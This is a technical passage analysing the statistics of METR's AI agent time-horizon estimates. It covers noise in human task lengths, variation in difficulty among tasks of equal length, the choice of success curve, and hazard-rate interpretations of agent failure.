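Barry's figure for estimated tasks is s = 1.05. With a true slope of 0.9, the fitted slope would be about 0.77. An agent's 50% horizon of two hours would not change, because errors in the two directions balance out, but its 80% horizon would fall from 26 minutes to 20.

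The longest recorded lengths in noisy data are likely to be overestimates, so the errors no longer cancel out among the longest tasks in the suite. If no task really took more than eight hours, errors of this size would still give about one in ten of the eight-hour tasks a recorded length of more than 30 hours. An agent that passed those tasks would look better than it is.

The shallower slope also raises the 50% horizon of a strong agent. Most of the tasks used to test such an agent are shorter than its horizon, and its success rate on them is high. A curve that falls more slowly from that high rate reaches 50% at a longer task length.

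### Correcting for the noise

As a first check, Barry capped all task lengths at eight hours. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent agents by 10–15% and had less effect on older agents and on 80% horizons. Some agents still had horizons above eight hours, so the highest estimates don't depend entirely on a few greatly exaggerated lengths. However, the cap doesn't correct overestimates that fall below eight hours, such as a two-hour task recorded as taking six.

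The second method, simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), makes the data noisier on purpose, measures how the horizon changes, and then works backwards to estimate the horizon without noise. Barry applied it in four steps:

1. Choose an amount of extra noise, λ, measured relative to the noise already in the data. At λ = 1, the extra noise has the same variance as the existing noise. For a task with n successful baselines, that variance is 0.78²/n in log length, and for an estimated task it is 1.05². The SWAA lengths stay the same.
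2. Create 200 noisy versions of the dataset for each value of λ, and refit the agent's horizon on each one.
3. Fit the formula e^(cλ) to the ratio between the noisy horizons and the original one. The number c describes how quickly the horizon grows as noise increases.
4. Set λ to −1, which stands for removing the existing noise. The corrected horizon is the original one multiplied by e^(−c).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowers the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This corresponds to a c of about 0.45, so doubling the noise variance would lengthen the estimated horizon by about 57%. The correction raises the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

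A fit in which all agents share one slope gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes before the correction and 7 hours 51 minutes after it. The two fits differed by more than three hours before the correction but by only 13 minutes after it. Barry also tried other curve shapes, and most of those that SIMEX could handle gave similar corrected horizons.

The uncertainty is still very large. SIMEX extrapolates from the effect of adding noise to the effect of removing it, and there are no data to check the extrapolation. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase. With one flexible curve, the method failed because some of the noisy fits never crossed 50%.

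Barry thinks correcting for noise might lower the strongest agents' 50% horizons by around 30%, but can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of agents before Claude Opus 4.5.

This correction goes in the opposite direction from the one for failed attempts. If both applied in full to Opus 4.6, lowering its horizon by 36% and raising it by 28–47%, the result would be only 6–18% below METR's original estimate. Applying either correction alone and treating the result as the true horizon would be risky.

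METR's confidence intervals don't include uncertainty about task lengths, because its bootstrap resamples the tasks but keeps each one's recorded length. ErnestScribbler added the uncertainty from having few attempts per task and from estimated lengths, and found that the intervals became 14% wider. The increase is modest because the intervals are already wide and because independent errors on different tasks partly cancel out.

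### Effects on the growth rate

Errors that all go in the same direction don't cancel out. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, close to one standard deviation of Barry's baseliner noise (a factor of e^0.78, or about 2.2).

Even a large error in the recorded task lengths could leave the growth rate of agents' horizons unchanged. If every recorded length is twice the true one, every agent's estimated horizon is also doubled. On a logarithmic chart of horizons against release dates, all the points move up by the same distance, so the slope of the trend stays the same.

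An error in the doubling time can change a forecast much more than an equal proportional error in the horizons. Kwa and colleagues (2025) started from o1's 39-minute horizon, assumed a doubling time of 218 days, and calculated that agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, about 4.8 years after o1's release. If all horizons were really half as long, that date would be only 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by another 4.8 years.

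An error that grows with task length does change the growth rate. Suppose recorded lengths are proportional to the true length raised to the power 1 + k. Then

log(recorded length) = constant + (1 + k) × log(true length)

Each increase in the logarithm of an agent's true horizon now looks 1 + k times as large. The measured growth rate is too high by the same factor, and the measured doubling time is too short.

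Kwa and colleagues found a similar error in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Its time estimates assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. For issues estimated to take less than 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues used 3.9 minutes, the geometric mean of the range's endpoints. Their baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of these issues, with a geometric mean of 33 minutes. Two issues in the one-to-four-hour category took an average of 132 minutes, close to the assumed 120.

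The time estimates for the short issues were therefore too low by a factor of about eight, while those for the longer issues were about right. Weak agents' horizons depend on the short issues, and were much shorter than on METR's tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's suite, while o1's was slightly longer on SWE-bench Verified. Horizons on the benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 agents on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the inaccurate estimates may partly explain the faster growth, though they had timed only six issues.

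Errors in METR's task length estimates could make growth in time horizons look slower or faster than it is. Ignoring failed human attempts shortens the estimates most for long tasks, and counting the time spent reading instructions lengthens them for short tasks. Both make growth look slower. The HCAST contributor suspects that METR's estimates for hard tasks are too high, which would make growth look faster.

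METR's January note argues that errors in the task lengths should have little effect on the long-run trend, because the lengths span a factor of about 10,000. Suppose the lengths are correct for the shortest tasks and twice too high for the longest, and the factor of overestimation grows in between as task length to the power k. Then k is log 2 / log 10,000, or 0.075, and the measured doubling time is only about 7% too short.

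Over a shorter period, the same error can have a much larger effect. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the long tasks have no baselines, so a systematic error in their lengths could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. In Time Horizon 1.1, the horizon rises from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released later the same year, which is 2.4 doublings. If the estimate for Opus 4.5 were twice its true value and Sonnet's were correct, the true increase would be only 1.4 doublings, and the measured growth rate would be about 70% too high.

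In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger baseliners tended to get the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data needed to check. If they did, the recorded lengths of hard tasks are too short compared with those of easy ones, and horizons have grown faster than METR estimates.

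## Tasks of equal length that differ in difficulty

Even if METR knew every human time exactly, two tasks of the same length could differ in how hard they are for an agent. This variation among tasks with the same human time is called the difficulty spread. METR's formula has no parameter for it, so every one-hour task counts as equally hard.

Kwa and colleagues list blackbox and symbolic regression among the hardest tasks for their length. In both, the agent has to work out a hidden function while limiting its queries to that function. Agents do badly when they have no easy way to check an answer. This difficulty can disappear from one agent to the next. According to METR's March 2026 note, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every run of one symbolic regression task, while Opus 4.6 passed 83% of its runs.

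To look for a general cause, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works or whether the task uses up a resource the agent can't replace. On HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than length predicted. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. The true share may be smaller, since Kwa and colleagues chose factors they expected to cause agents trouble.

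### Half of the tasks or half of the attempts

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the agent has an even chance on every run of every task, or that it always passes half of the tasks and always fails the other half. METR's fit is the same in both cases, because for tasks of the same length and weight, the log-likelihood depends only on their average success rate. Ten tasks with a rate of 0.5 have the same effect on the curve as five with a rate of 1 and five with a rate of 0.

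Repeated runs can distinguish the two cases. If every run were a fair coin toss, six runs on a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶). In METR's figures for GPT-5, mentioned earlier, all runs agreed on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. Half of those tasks were passed every time and half were failed every time, which puts GPT-5 between the two cases.

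These proportions show how much one run reveals about the next. Assume that GPT-5 has an even chance on each run of the tasks with mixed results. If it passes a randomly chosen task from this range once, the probability that it passes again is

(1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4) / (1/2) = 5/6

After a failure, the probability that the next run passes is 1/6. This matters to anyone who can check an agent's work and rerun it after a failure. If every run were a coin toss, at least one of five runs would pass 97% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, the figure is about 66%, because it fails a third of the tasks however often it tries.

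The pattern holds across the whole suite, as Nguyen and Fithian's figure of 83% unanimous results shows.

Only part of this agreement comes from the spread in difficulty. Some tasks are hard for every agent, but others suit one agent better than another of equal ability, so Nguyen and Fithian's model allows an agent's runs on a task to be correlated even after accounting for the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. Still, part of the effect is clearly shared across agents. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors in different agents' horizon estimates are highly correlated, because a suite whose tasks happen to be easy for their length raises every agent's estimate.

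### Moss's estimate of the spread

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the spread directly, using results from Time Horizon 1.1. The analysis returns to the standard two-parameter model, in which each task has its own slope and its own difficulty, b. It then links difficulty to human time:

b_task = c + κ × log t_task + τ × z_task

Here c and κ define a straight line relating average difficulty to log human time. The last term is the task's departure from that line, where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution and τ sets the size of the departures. METR's model is the case where τ is zero.

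Moss fitted all the agents and tasks jointly, using Bayesian methods, which update assumed distributions for the parameters, called priors, with the data. Moss estimated τ at 1.51. Dividing τ by κ converts it to the logarithm of a time, so one standard deviation of difficulty corresponds to a 4.7-fold change in length.

A task that takes people 10 minutes, but is one standard deviation harder than average for its length, is as hard for agents as a typical 47-minute task. At two standard deviations harder, it is as hard as a typical task of nearly four hours. A 10-minute task that is one standard deviation easier than average is as hard as a typical two-minute task.

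This large spread is compatible with the close relationship that Liu and colleagues found between difficulty and log human time on METR's tasks (R² of 0.81), because the suite covers a wide range of lengths. If lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a factor of 10,000, then even with an R² of 0.81, the difficulty of equally long tasks would have a standard deviation equivalent to about a 3.6-fold change in human time. Human time can therefore separate ten-second tasks from ten-hour tasks very well but be a poor guide to which of two one-hour tasks an agent will pass.

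### Typical and marginal horizons

Once tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an "80% horizon" can mean two things. Moss calls them typical and marginal:

- The typical horizon is the human time at which the agent has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length.
- The marginal horizon is the human time at which the agent has an 80% chance on a task drawn at random from those of that length.

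To compare them, let h be the agent's 50% horizon and β the slope of its success curve on log length, for now the same for every task. Let u be how much harder a task is than average for its length, measured in log length. The agent's chance on that task is

p(t, u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t − u)))

The typical curve sets u to zero. The marginal curve averages p(t, u) over u, which is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. For Moss's estimate, s = log 4.7 = 1.55.

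At t = h, the agent's chance of passing a task with excess difficulty u is 1/(1 + e^(βu)). Its chance on a task that is easier than average by the same amount is 1/(1 + e^(−βu)). These two probabilities add up to 1, and the normal distribution makes both tasks equally common, so the average is exactly 50%. The typical and marginal 50% horizons are therefore the same.

The typical and marginal horizons differ at 80%. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and a slope of 2, so its typical 80% horizon is one hour. A one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than average has an effective length of 282 minutes, and the agent's chance of passing it is 15%. A one-hour task that is one standard deviation easier has an effective length of 13 minutes, and the chance is 99%. The extra difficulty lowers the agent's chance by 65 percentage points from 80%, but the reduced difficulty raises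 it by only 19, because a probability can't exceed 100%. The agent's average over all one-hour tasks is therefore well below 80%, so its marginal 80% horizon is shorter than an hour. For success rates below 50%, the effect is reversed and the marginal horizon is longer than the typical one.

The size of the gap depends on the slope. With a two-hour horizon and a 4.7-fold spread, averaging the curves numerically gives:

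| Slope on a single task | Typical 80% horizon | Marginal 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 min | 5.4 min | 1.4 |
| 1 | 30 min | 17 min | 1.7 |
| 2 | 60 min | 27 min | 2.2 |
| Infinitely steep | 120 min | 33 min | 3.7 |

In the last row, the agent always passes tasks with an effective length below two hours and always fails those above it. In a normal distribution, 80% of values are less than 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the marginal horizon is shorter than the typical one by a factor of 4.7^0.84, or about 3.7. No common slope can produce a larger gap with this spread.

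### A gap larger than the spread allows

Moss reports much larger gaps. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon is 21.1 minutes and the marginal one is 0.8 minutes, a ratio of 26. On Moss's linear trend, agents reach a one-month typical 80% horizon in February 2029 and a one-month marginal 80% horizon in October 2030. With horizons doubling every 4.3 months, that 20-month difference corresponds to a ratio of 25 between the two horizons, almost the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

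The published numbers don't support Moss's claim that variation in difficulty alone explains the gap. A 0.8-minute task that is two standard deviations harder than average has an effective length of about 18 minutes. That is below 21.1 minutes, so if all tasks had the same slope, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have at least an 80% chance of passing it. About 98% of 0.8-minute tasks would be easier, so the average chance over all of them would be far above 80%, and the marginal horizon would have to be much longer than 0.8 minutes.

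The slopes, which vary by task in Moss's model, may explain the remainder. Every agent, whatever its ability, has about a 50% chance of passing a task with a slope near zero. If two fifths of tasks were like this and an agent always passed the rest, its average success rate would be 80%. A moderately large share of tasks with shallow slopes could therefore greatly lower the marginal horizon without changing the typical one. Barry pointed out in reply to Moss that when slopes vary by task, the horizon calculation must also average over them.

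Slopes seem to vary between tasks. Liu and colleagues, who also gave each task its own slope, found that their success curves were uneven because tasks differed in both slope and difficulty. But the data are too limited to estimate every slope precisely. Recent agents pass nearly all the SWAA tasks, which leaves little evidence of how steeply success changes with ability, so the priors probably strongly influence the estimated slopes for those tasks. Moss let AI coding tools choose the priors and didn't test how much the results depend on them. In the discussion that followed, nobody established how much of the gap came from the slopes.

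### Which horizon METR estimates

Moss argues that METR's model doesn't account for variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length, so its 80% horizons are roughly those for tasks of typical difficulty and overstate what agents can do by about an order of magnitude. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, while Moss's marginal horizon was 0.8 minutes.

Thomas Kwa, the first author of the METR paper, replied that METR's method is closer to computing the marginal horizon. When METR fits the curve, the data for one-hour tasks include every run on tasks of about that length, easy or hard. METR never calculates an average difficulty for each length, so it cannot obtain a typical horizon. Kwa also compared the 80% horizons for what he took to be Claude Opus 4.5. Moss's typical horizon was around 110 minutes and Moss's marginal horizon was 5 minutes, while METR's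 horizon was 42 minutes.

Barry agreed with Kwa. A model with an explicit term for the difficulty spread has to average over that term to get a marginal horizon. Without the term, the fitted slope already reflects the spread, because the model is fitted to success rates averaged over easy and hard tasks.

Averaging logistic curves over a normal spread of difficulty gives roughly another logistic curve, with a shallower slope. The formula for that slope is the one given earlier for noise in the recorded lengths, with s now standing for the difficulty spread. In the two-hour example, a slope of 2 on individual tasks becomes about 0.92 for the average over tasks. METR's formula then gives an 80% horizon of 120 × 4^(−1/0.92), or about 26 minutes, which is close to the exact marginal horizon of 27 minutes but well below the typical horizon of 60 minutes. The slopes METR fitted to its original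 agents, mostly between 0.7 and 1.1, are about what we would expect from steep curves on individual tasks and a difficulty spread as large as Moss's.

Moss conceded that it was wrong to describe METR's figure as the typical horizon, but doubted that it was the marginal one either, because METR doesn't integrate over the variation in difficulty. This objection seems weaker than Barry's argument, because averaging the results at each length estimates the marginal success rate without any integration. The objection is right only in that the average of many logistic curves isn't exactly logistic. The mismatch is small in the example above, but could be larger with a different distribution of difficulties. The body of the post still says that METR computes roughly the typical horizon.

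A more direct check is to estimate success rates without assuming a logistic curve or a model of difficulty. For METR's March note, Barry did this with a smoother that estimates the success rate at each length from the results on tasks of similar length. Before any correction for noise, it gives Claude Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, compared with about 70 from METR's formula. If the marginal horizon were ten times shorter, the smoother should have given a much shorter estimate, since the agent's failures on short tasks would appear in the raw success rates. Nguyen and Fithian's model, which explicitly averages over a range of difficulties, also gives the strongest agents nearly the same success curves as a logistic regression.

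### How much of the spread is noise

Barry also objected that Moss's estimate uses a single τ for all tasks, including those whose lengths METR estimated without a usable human baseline. If a researcher guesses that a task takes an hour and it takes four, the task will look unusually hard for its length, and Moss's model will count this error as part of the difficulty spread. Moss had already warned that treating the human times as exact probably exaggerates the difference between the typical and marginal 80% horizons.

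A rough calculation from Barry's later measurements suggests that noise in the task lengths makes up a little under a fifth of the variance that Moss attributes to difficulty. This assumes that 66 of the 228 tasks have estimated lengths, the 66 SWAA tasks have no noise, and the others have two or three successful baselines each. Removing the noise would reduce the spread from 4.7-fold to about 4.1-fold, which is still large. The maximum gap between the two 80% horizons would fall from 3.7-fold to about 3.3-fold.

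Korenblit, a data science undergraduate who replied to Moss, extended the model with a layer that treats human times as uncertain. Raising the assumed error in the estimated task lengths from 0.8 to 1.25 on the log scale didn't change the results much, though Korenblit doesn't report the typical and marginal horizons separately.

The noise also affects which horizon METR should report. Barry defines an agent's 80% horizon as the baseliner time at which it has an expected 80% chance of success on a single attempt. This is a marginal horizon for tasks whose lengths come from real baselines. An agent's average success on tasks that someone guessed would take an hour is a different quantity, because some of those tasks are actually shorter or longer. Kwa expects METR's 80% horizon to be shorter than both the marginal and typical horizons, because noise and real differences in difficulty both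 flatten METR's curve. Removing the noise would give the marginal horizon, and removing the differences in difficulty as well would give the typical horizon, which is longer.

Barry had built a separate Bayesian model that kept the two kinds of task apart and calculated horizons only from those with baselines. On the original suite, it gave recent agents marginal 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's were about a tenth of METR's. The 50% horizons were often somewhat longer too, so part of the increase probably came from the choice of tasks. Most of the differences were also within the margin of error. In a March note, Barry suggests that correcting for noise in the lengths would increase 80% horizons by less, perhaps 20%, though anything from zero to 50% is possible.

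Moss, Kwa and Barry agree that the marginal horizon is the one to estimate, since someone who gives an agent a one-hour task usually doesn't know whether it is easy or hard for its length. Nguyen and Fithian also define a horizon this way, using the average success rate over tasks of a given length. The evidence suggests that METR's 80% figures approximate the marginal horizon, and that they are more likely to be somewhat too short than ten times too long. The typical horizon is much less certain because it depends on how much of the spread in difficulty is real. The data Moss used have only one recorded time per task, so they can't distinguish a hard task from a badly timed one. In March 2026, METR still listed task-specific slopes and separate difficulties for agents as changes it had yet to make. Barry thought these changes were relatively unlikely to move the estimates outside the existing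 confidence intervals.

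## The slope and shape of the success curve

METR's formula gives each agent one slope, which fixes the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons. Results at any task length can change that slope, so an agent's failures on tasks that take people a few minutes can affect its estimated horizon, even if that horizon is many hours long.

### How easy failures flatten the curve

The logistic curve has thin tails. As tasks get much shorter than an agent's horizon, the predicted chance of failure quickly approaches zero, and the likelihood heavily penalises failures that were predicted to be very unlikely. Suppose the curve predicts 99.9% success on a very short task, but the agent passes only 90% of its runs. That task lowers the log-likelihood by 0.69, about as much as if the curve had predicted 50% success. Lowering the prediction to 98% reduces the loss to 0.41.

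The fit has only two parameters, so it can lower its predictions for short tasks only by moving the whole curve towards shorter lengths or by flattening it. Moving the curve would worsen the predictions for medium-length tasks, so the fit mostly flattens it. A flatter curve that still matches a high success rate at medium lengths falls to 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so there is little data at the long end to counter this effect.

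Barry demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitting the curve. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. By METR's formula, these horizons correspond to a slope of about 0.6 before the change and at least 0.9 after it.

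The drop in the 50% horizon is the more worrying result, because Barry changed no results for tasks near that length. The test erased real failures, so the longer 80% horizon doesn't mean the original was wrong. Opus 4.6 was the only agent whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this test, probably because its horizon was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

A single smooth curve is also an awkward fit for the jump in success rates that Kwa and colleagues noticed between the SWAA tasks, which take under a minute, and the longer HCAST tasks. But Barry found that dropping the SWAA tasks changes horizons by less than 10%, so failures on HCAST tasks of one to 15 minutes probably flatten Opus 4.6's curve more than failures on tasks lasting seconds.

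### The regularisation error

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program made the curves flatter still. It used regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values, and maximised

C × log L − β²

where log L is the weighted log-likelihood and C was 10. A steep slope had to improve the fit by enough to pay for its own square. The penalty pulled β towards zero, the value at which task length makes no difference to success, and METR had no good reason to favour slopes near zero.

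The effect on the 50% horizon depended on where an agent's horizon lay within the suite. Imagine that the data fix an agent's success rate at 15 minutes, near the middle of the range of lengths, and that the penalty lowers the slope from 0.9 to 0.85:

| Success rate at 15 minutes | 50% horizon, slope 0.9 | 50% horizon, slope 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (strong agent) | 172 min | 199 min |
| 50% (middling agent) | 15 min | 15 min |
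| 10% (weak agent) | 1.3 min | 1.1 min |

The flatter curve falls from 90% to 50% over a larger increase in task length, so the strong agent's horizon grows. The weak agent's horizon shrinks, because tasks have to be shorter before the flatter curve rises from 10% to 50%.

Barry found the same pattern in METR's estimates. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent agents by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The penalty had also generally shortened 80% horizons, especially those of earlier agents. This fits the formula, in which the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon times 4^(−1/β). The penalty reduced both factors for a weak agent, but for a strong agent it lengthened the 50% horizon, which offset part of the reduction in the other factor.

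Kwa and colleagues reported in 2025 that regularisation made little difference, but they were checking its effect on the growth trend across agents. The error it caused became important as agents' time horizons approached the length of the suite's longest tasks. METR's program still includes the penalty, but with C increased to 100,000, its effect is negligible.

### Alternative curves

Barry then asked whether it would help to pull slopes towards their average instead of towards zero. Predictions on unseen tasks kept improving as the pull became stronger. The limiting case is a single slope shared by all agents:

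p = σ(β × (log h_agent − log t_task))

When all agents share one slope, an agent's odd failures on easy tasks have little effect on it, because every other agent's results also help determine it. However, the model can't represent an agent that is unusually reliable or unreliable for its 50% horizon. Every agent's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon adds no information about the agent.

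Barry's other alternatives deal with easy failures in different ways:

- A reliability ceiling multiplies the logistic probability by 0.995, so the predicted failure rate never drops below 0.5%. Barry chose the number with research on human reliability in mind, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. A variant also allows an agent's runs on the same task to be correlated.
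- The Cauchy curve, 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, has much thicker tails. Five units above the midpoint it still allows a 6% failure rate, compared with 0.7% for the logistic.
- The Weibull curve comes from the statistics of lifetimes and treats failure at a task as a death. Hamilton (2026) had already fitted it to METR's data.
- Least-squares fits minimise the squared difference between predicted and observed success rates. A confident wrong prediction can cost at most 1 on this measure, while its cost under the log-likelihood has no limit. Barry tried this with both the logistic and the Cauchy curve.
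- Non-parametric fits assume no formula for the curve. They include a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length, a local linear smoother, a spline made of joined polynomial pieces, and an isotonic fit, which requires only that success never rises with length.

For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods give 50% horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differ by a factor of about 2. Most lower the 50% horizon and raise the 80% horizon. Across recent agents, the largest changes are a 35% cut in the 50% horizon and a doubling of the 80% horizon. Barry wanted to show the range of possible outcomes and didn't tune each method carefully.

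Barry's figures imply the following approximate horizons for Opus 4.6, before any correction for noise in the task lengths. The last column extends each curve to a 99% success rate:

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12 h | 70 min | 19 seconds |
| Logistic, reliability ceiling | 11 h 10 min | 77 min | 11 seconds |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 68 min | 8 seconds |
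| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 96 min | 2 minutes |

The ceiling changes the 50% horizon by less than an hour, so a half-percent allowance for careless errors doesn't account for much of the flattening.

### Testing the curves on unseen tasks

A more flexible curve nearly always fits the data used to fit it better, so Barry compared the methods on results not used in the fitting. For each agent and each task family, Barry removed that agent's runs on the whole family, refitted the curve and predicted the missing success rates. Removing single tasks would have been too easy a test, because tasks in one family are often very similar. Barry scored the predictions by squared error and likelihood.

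The shared slope did best on both measures. The local smoother, the Weibull curve, the reliability ceiling and METR's fit, with or without the old penalty, performed similarly. Agents may differ in their true slopes, but the data are too noisy for separate estimates to improve the predictions.

This test may have favored the shared slope. When Barry removed one agent's results on a family, the other agents' results on that family stayed in the data and could still influence the slope. Nguyen and Fithian avoided this by dividing the 79 families into five groups and predicting all agents' results on each group using only results from the other four groups.

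They used four scores, each with three ways of weighting the tasks. Two of the scores measure predicted probabilities, and the other two measure the horizons directly. The score for the 50% horizon counts failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. The score for the 80% horizon counts the same outcomes but gives four times as much weight to a failure on a shorter task as to a success on a longer one.

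The shared slope scored better on 11 of the 12 combinations, all except the 50% horizon with all tasks weighted equally. The case for a shared slope is therefore good overall but slightly weaker for the 50% horizon, the number METR publishes most prominently.

Barry's separate splines for each agent did not outperform the shared slope, but Nguyen and Fithian found that a single spline shared by all agents does outperform that slope.

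### Guessing and the bottom of the curve

METR's formula makes no allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, which create the opposite problem from careless errors. If the slope is 1 and an agent passes 25% of three-second tasks by guessing, the formula gives it a horizon of one second, compared with GPT-2's published horizon of two seconds.

Birnbaum's guessing floor would correct this, but METR would then have to choose whether the horizon is the task length at which observed success is 50% or the length at which success without guessing is 50%. With a floor of 0.25, an agent that passes half its runs is performing as if it knew the answer a third of the time and guessed otherwise (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2). The floor would also have to differ between tasks, because guessing doesn't help when the task is to write a working program.

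The question hardly matters for recent agents, because they pass nearly all the short multiple-choice tasks and their horizons depend on longer tasks. It also matters little for the trend. In METR's January note, Kwa writes that changing GPT-2's horizon from 0.5 to 3 seconds would barely change the trend's slope.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

Extrapolated 99% horizons for Opus 4.6 range from eight seconds to two minutes depending on the curve used, and the curves predict unseen results almost equally well. Most of that range falls within the lengths of the SWAA tasks, so a 99% horizon would describe how reliably an agent picks file names or completes words of code.

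Kwa and colleagues said in 2025 that they couldn't confidently measure even a 95% horizon. METR adds on its page of estimates that the extra tasks needed for a 99% horizon would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and to time people on. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends are very close, but a growth rate alone doesn't determine how long a 99% horizon is today.

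Rerunning the same tasks wouldn't solve the problem, because someone who needs 99% reliability wants to know about tasks outside the suite. Hamilton estimates that telling two curves apart at failure rates around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 reasonably independent tasks, while METR's suite has 228.

### Reading the curve as a risk of failure over time

Some researchers have tried to choose between the curves by asking how agents fail. Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, describes failure by its hazard rate, which is the risk of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. For agents, time means progress through a task, measured in human minutes, and survival means having made no fatal mistake yet.

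The simplest assumption is that the hazard never changes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that this fits METR's original data about as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter per agent instead of two. The success rate on a task of length t is

p = 2^(−t/h)

which is the law of radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that passes half of all one-day tasks passes a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to get through both days without a fatal error.

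Under this model the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. Ord argued that the fit was indirect evidence that tasks consist of many steps, all of which an agent must get right, and that agents seldom recover from mistakes.

People did not show a constant hazard. Baseliners succeeded about 50% of the time at an hour and a half. A constant hazard would imply 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their errors, or that the curve mixes people of different ability.

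*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* tested the constant hazard on a different set of problems. It sorted the problems by human time into six groups and compared each AI system's success rates with an exponential curve. The median R² over 22 systems was 0.92, but only 0.47 for GPT-5.1. This is a lenient test, because it uses at most six points per system and leaves out groups in which the system solved nothing.

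### Declining hazards

The Weibull curve allows the hazard to change:

p = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. With k = 0.6, for example, the hazard ten hours into a task is 40% of the hazard after one hour.

Hamilton found k below 1 for every agent, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best agents and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton read this as a sign that agents become less likely to fail once they get through the start of a task, and that this effect is much stronger in people. More capable agents had lower hazards overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

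These results changed Ord's mind. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord's post of 4 February 2026, concludes that agents probably don't have a half-life. A more general curve always fits at least as well, so the better fit alone would not have been convincing. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every agent.

The Weibull curve doesn't fit the data better than METR's logistic curve, however. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve was the better fit for seven AI systems, and a joint analysis slightly favoured the logistic. Both Hamilton and Ord lean towards the Weibull because they find it a more plausible account of how agents fail. Ord says it makes the 99% horizon 20 times shorter than METR's curve does. For Opus 4.6, the fits in the earlier table give a factor of only two or three, so the size of the difference between the curves is also uncertain.

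### Why the curve can't reveal the hazard

A falling curve of this kind can also arise when no task has a falling hazard. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 73% on half-hour tasks, 36% on four-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. If we read these averages as the survival curve of a single process, the hazard falls from 0.63 per hour over the first half hour to 0.09 per hour between hours four and eight.

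The apparent hazard falls sevenfold because the agent's successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier kind. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that it can account for every METR curve with a slope of 1 or less, because each such curve is exactly the average of some mix of constant hazards.

The case of slope 1 takes one line to check. Let the hazard λ vary between tasks with density h × e^(−hλ), an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate at length t is then

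∫ e^(−λt) × h e^(−hλ) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

which is METR's formula with β = 1. Slopes below 1 need a wider spread of hazards.

Zhao also considered tasks that share a Weibull shape k but vary in difficulty, with the same mix of difficulty at every length. Such tasks can produce a METR curve with slope β whenever k is at least β. A slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2). A slope above 1 would imply a rising hazard, but most of METR's fitted slopes are below 1.

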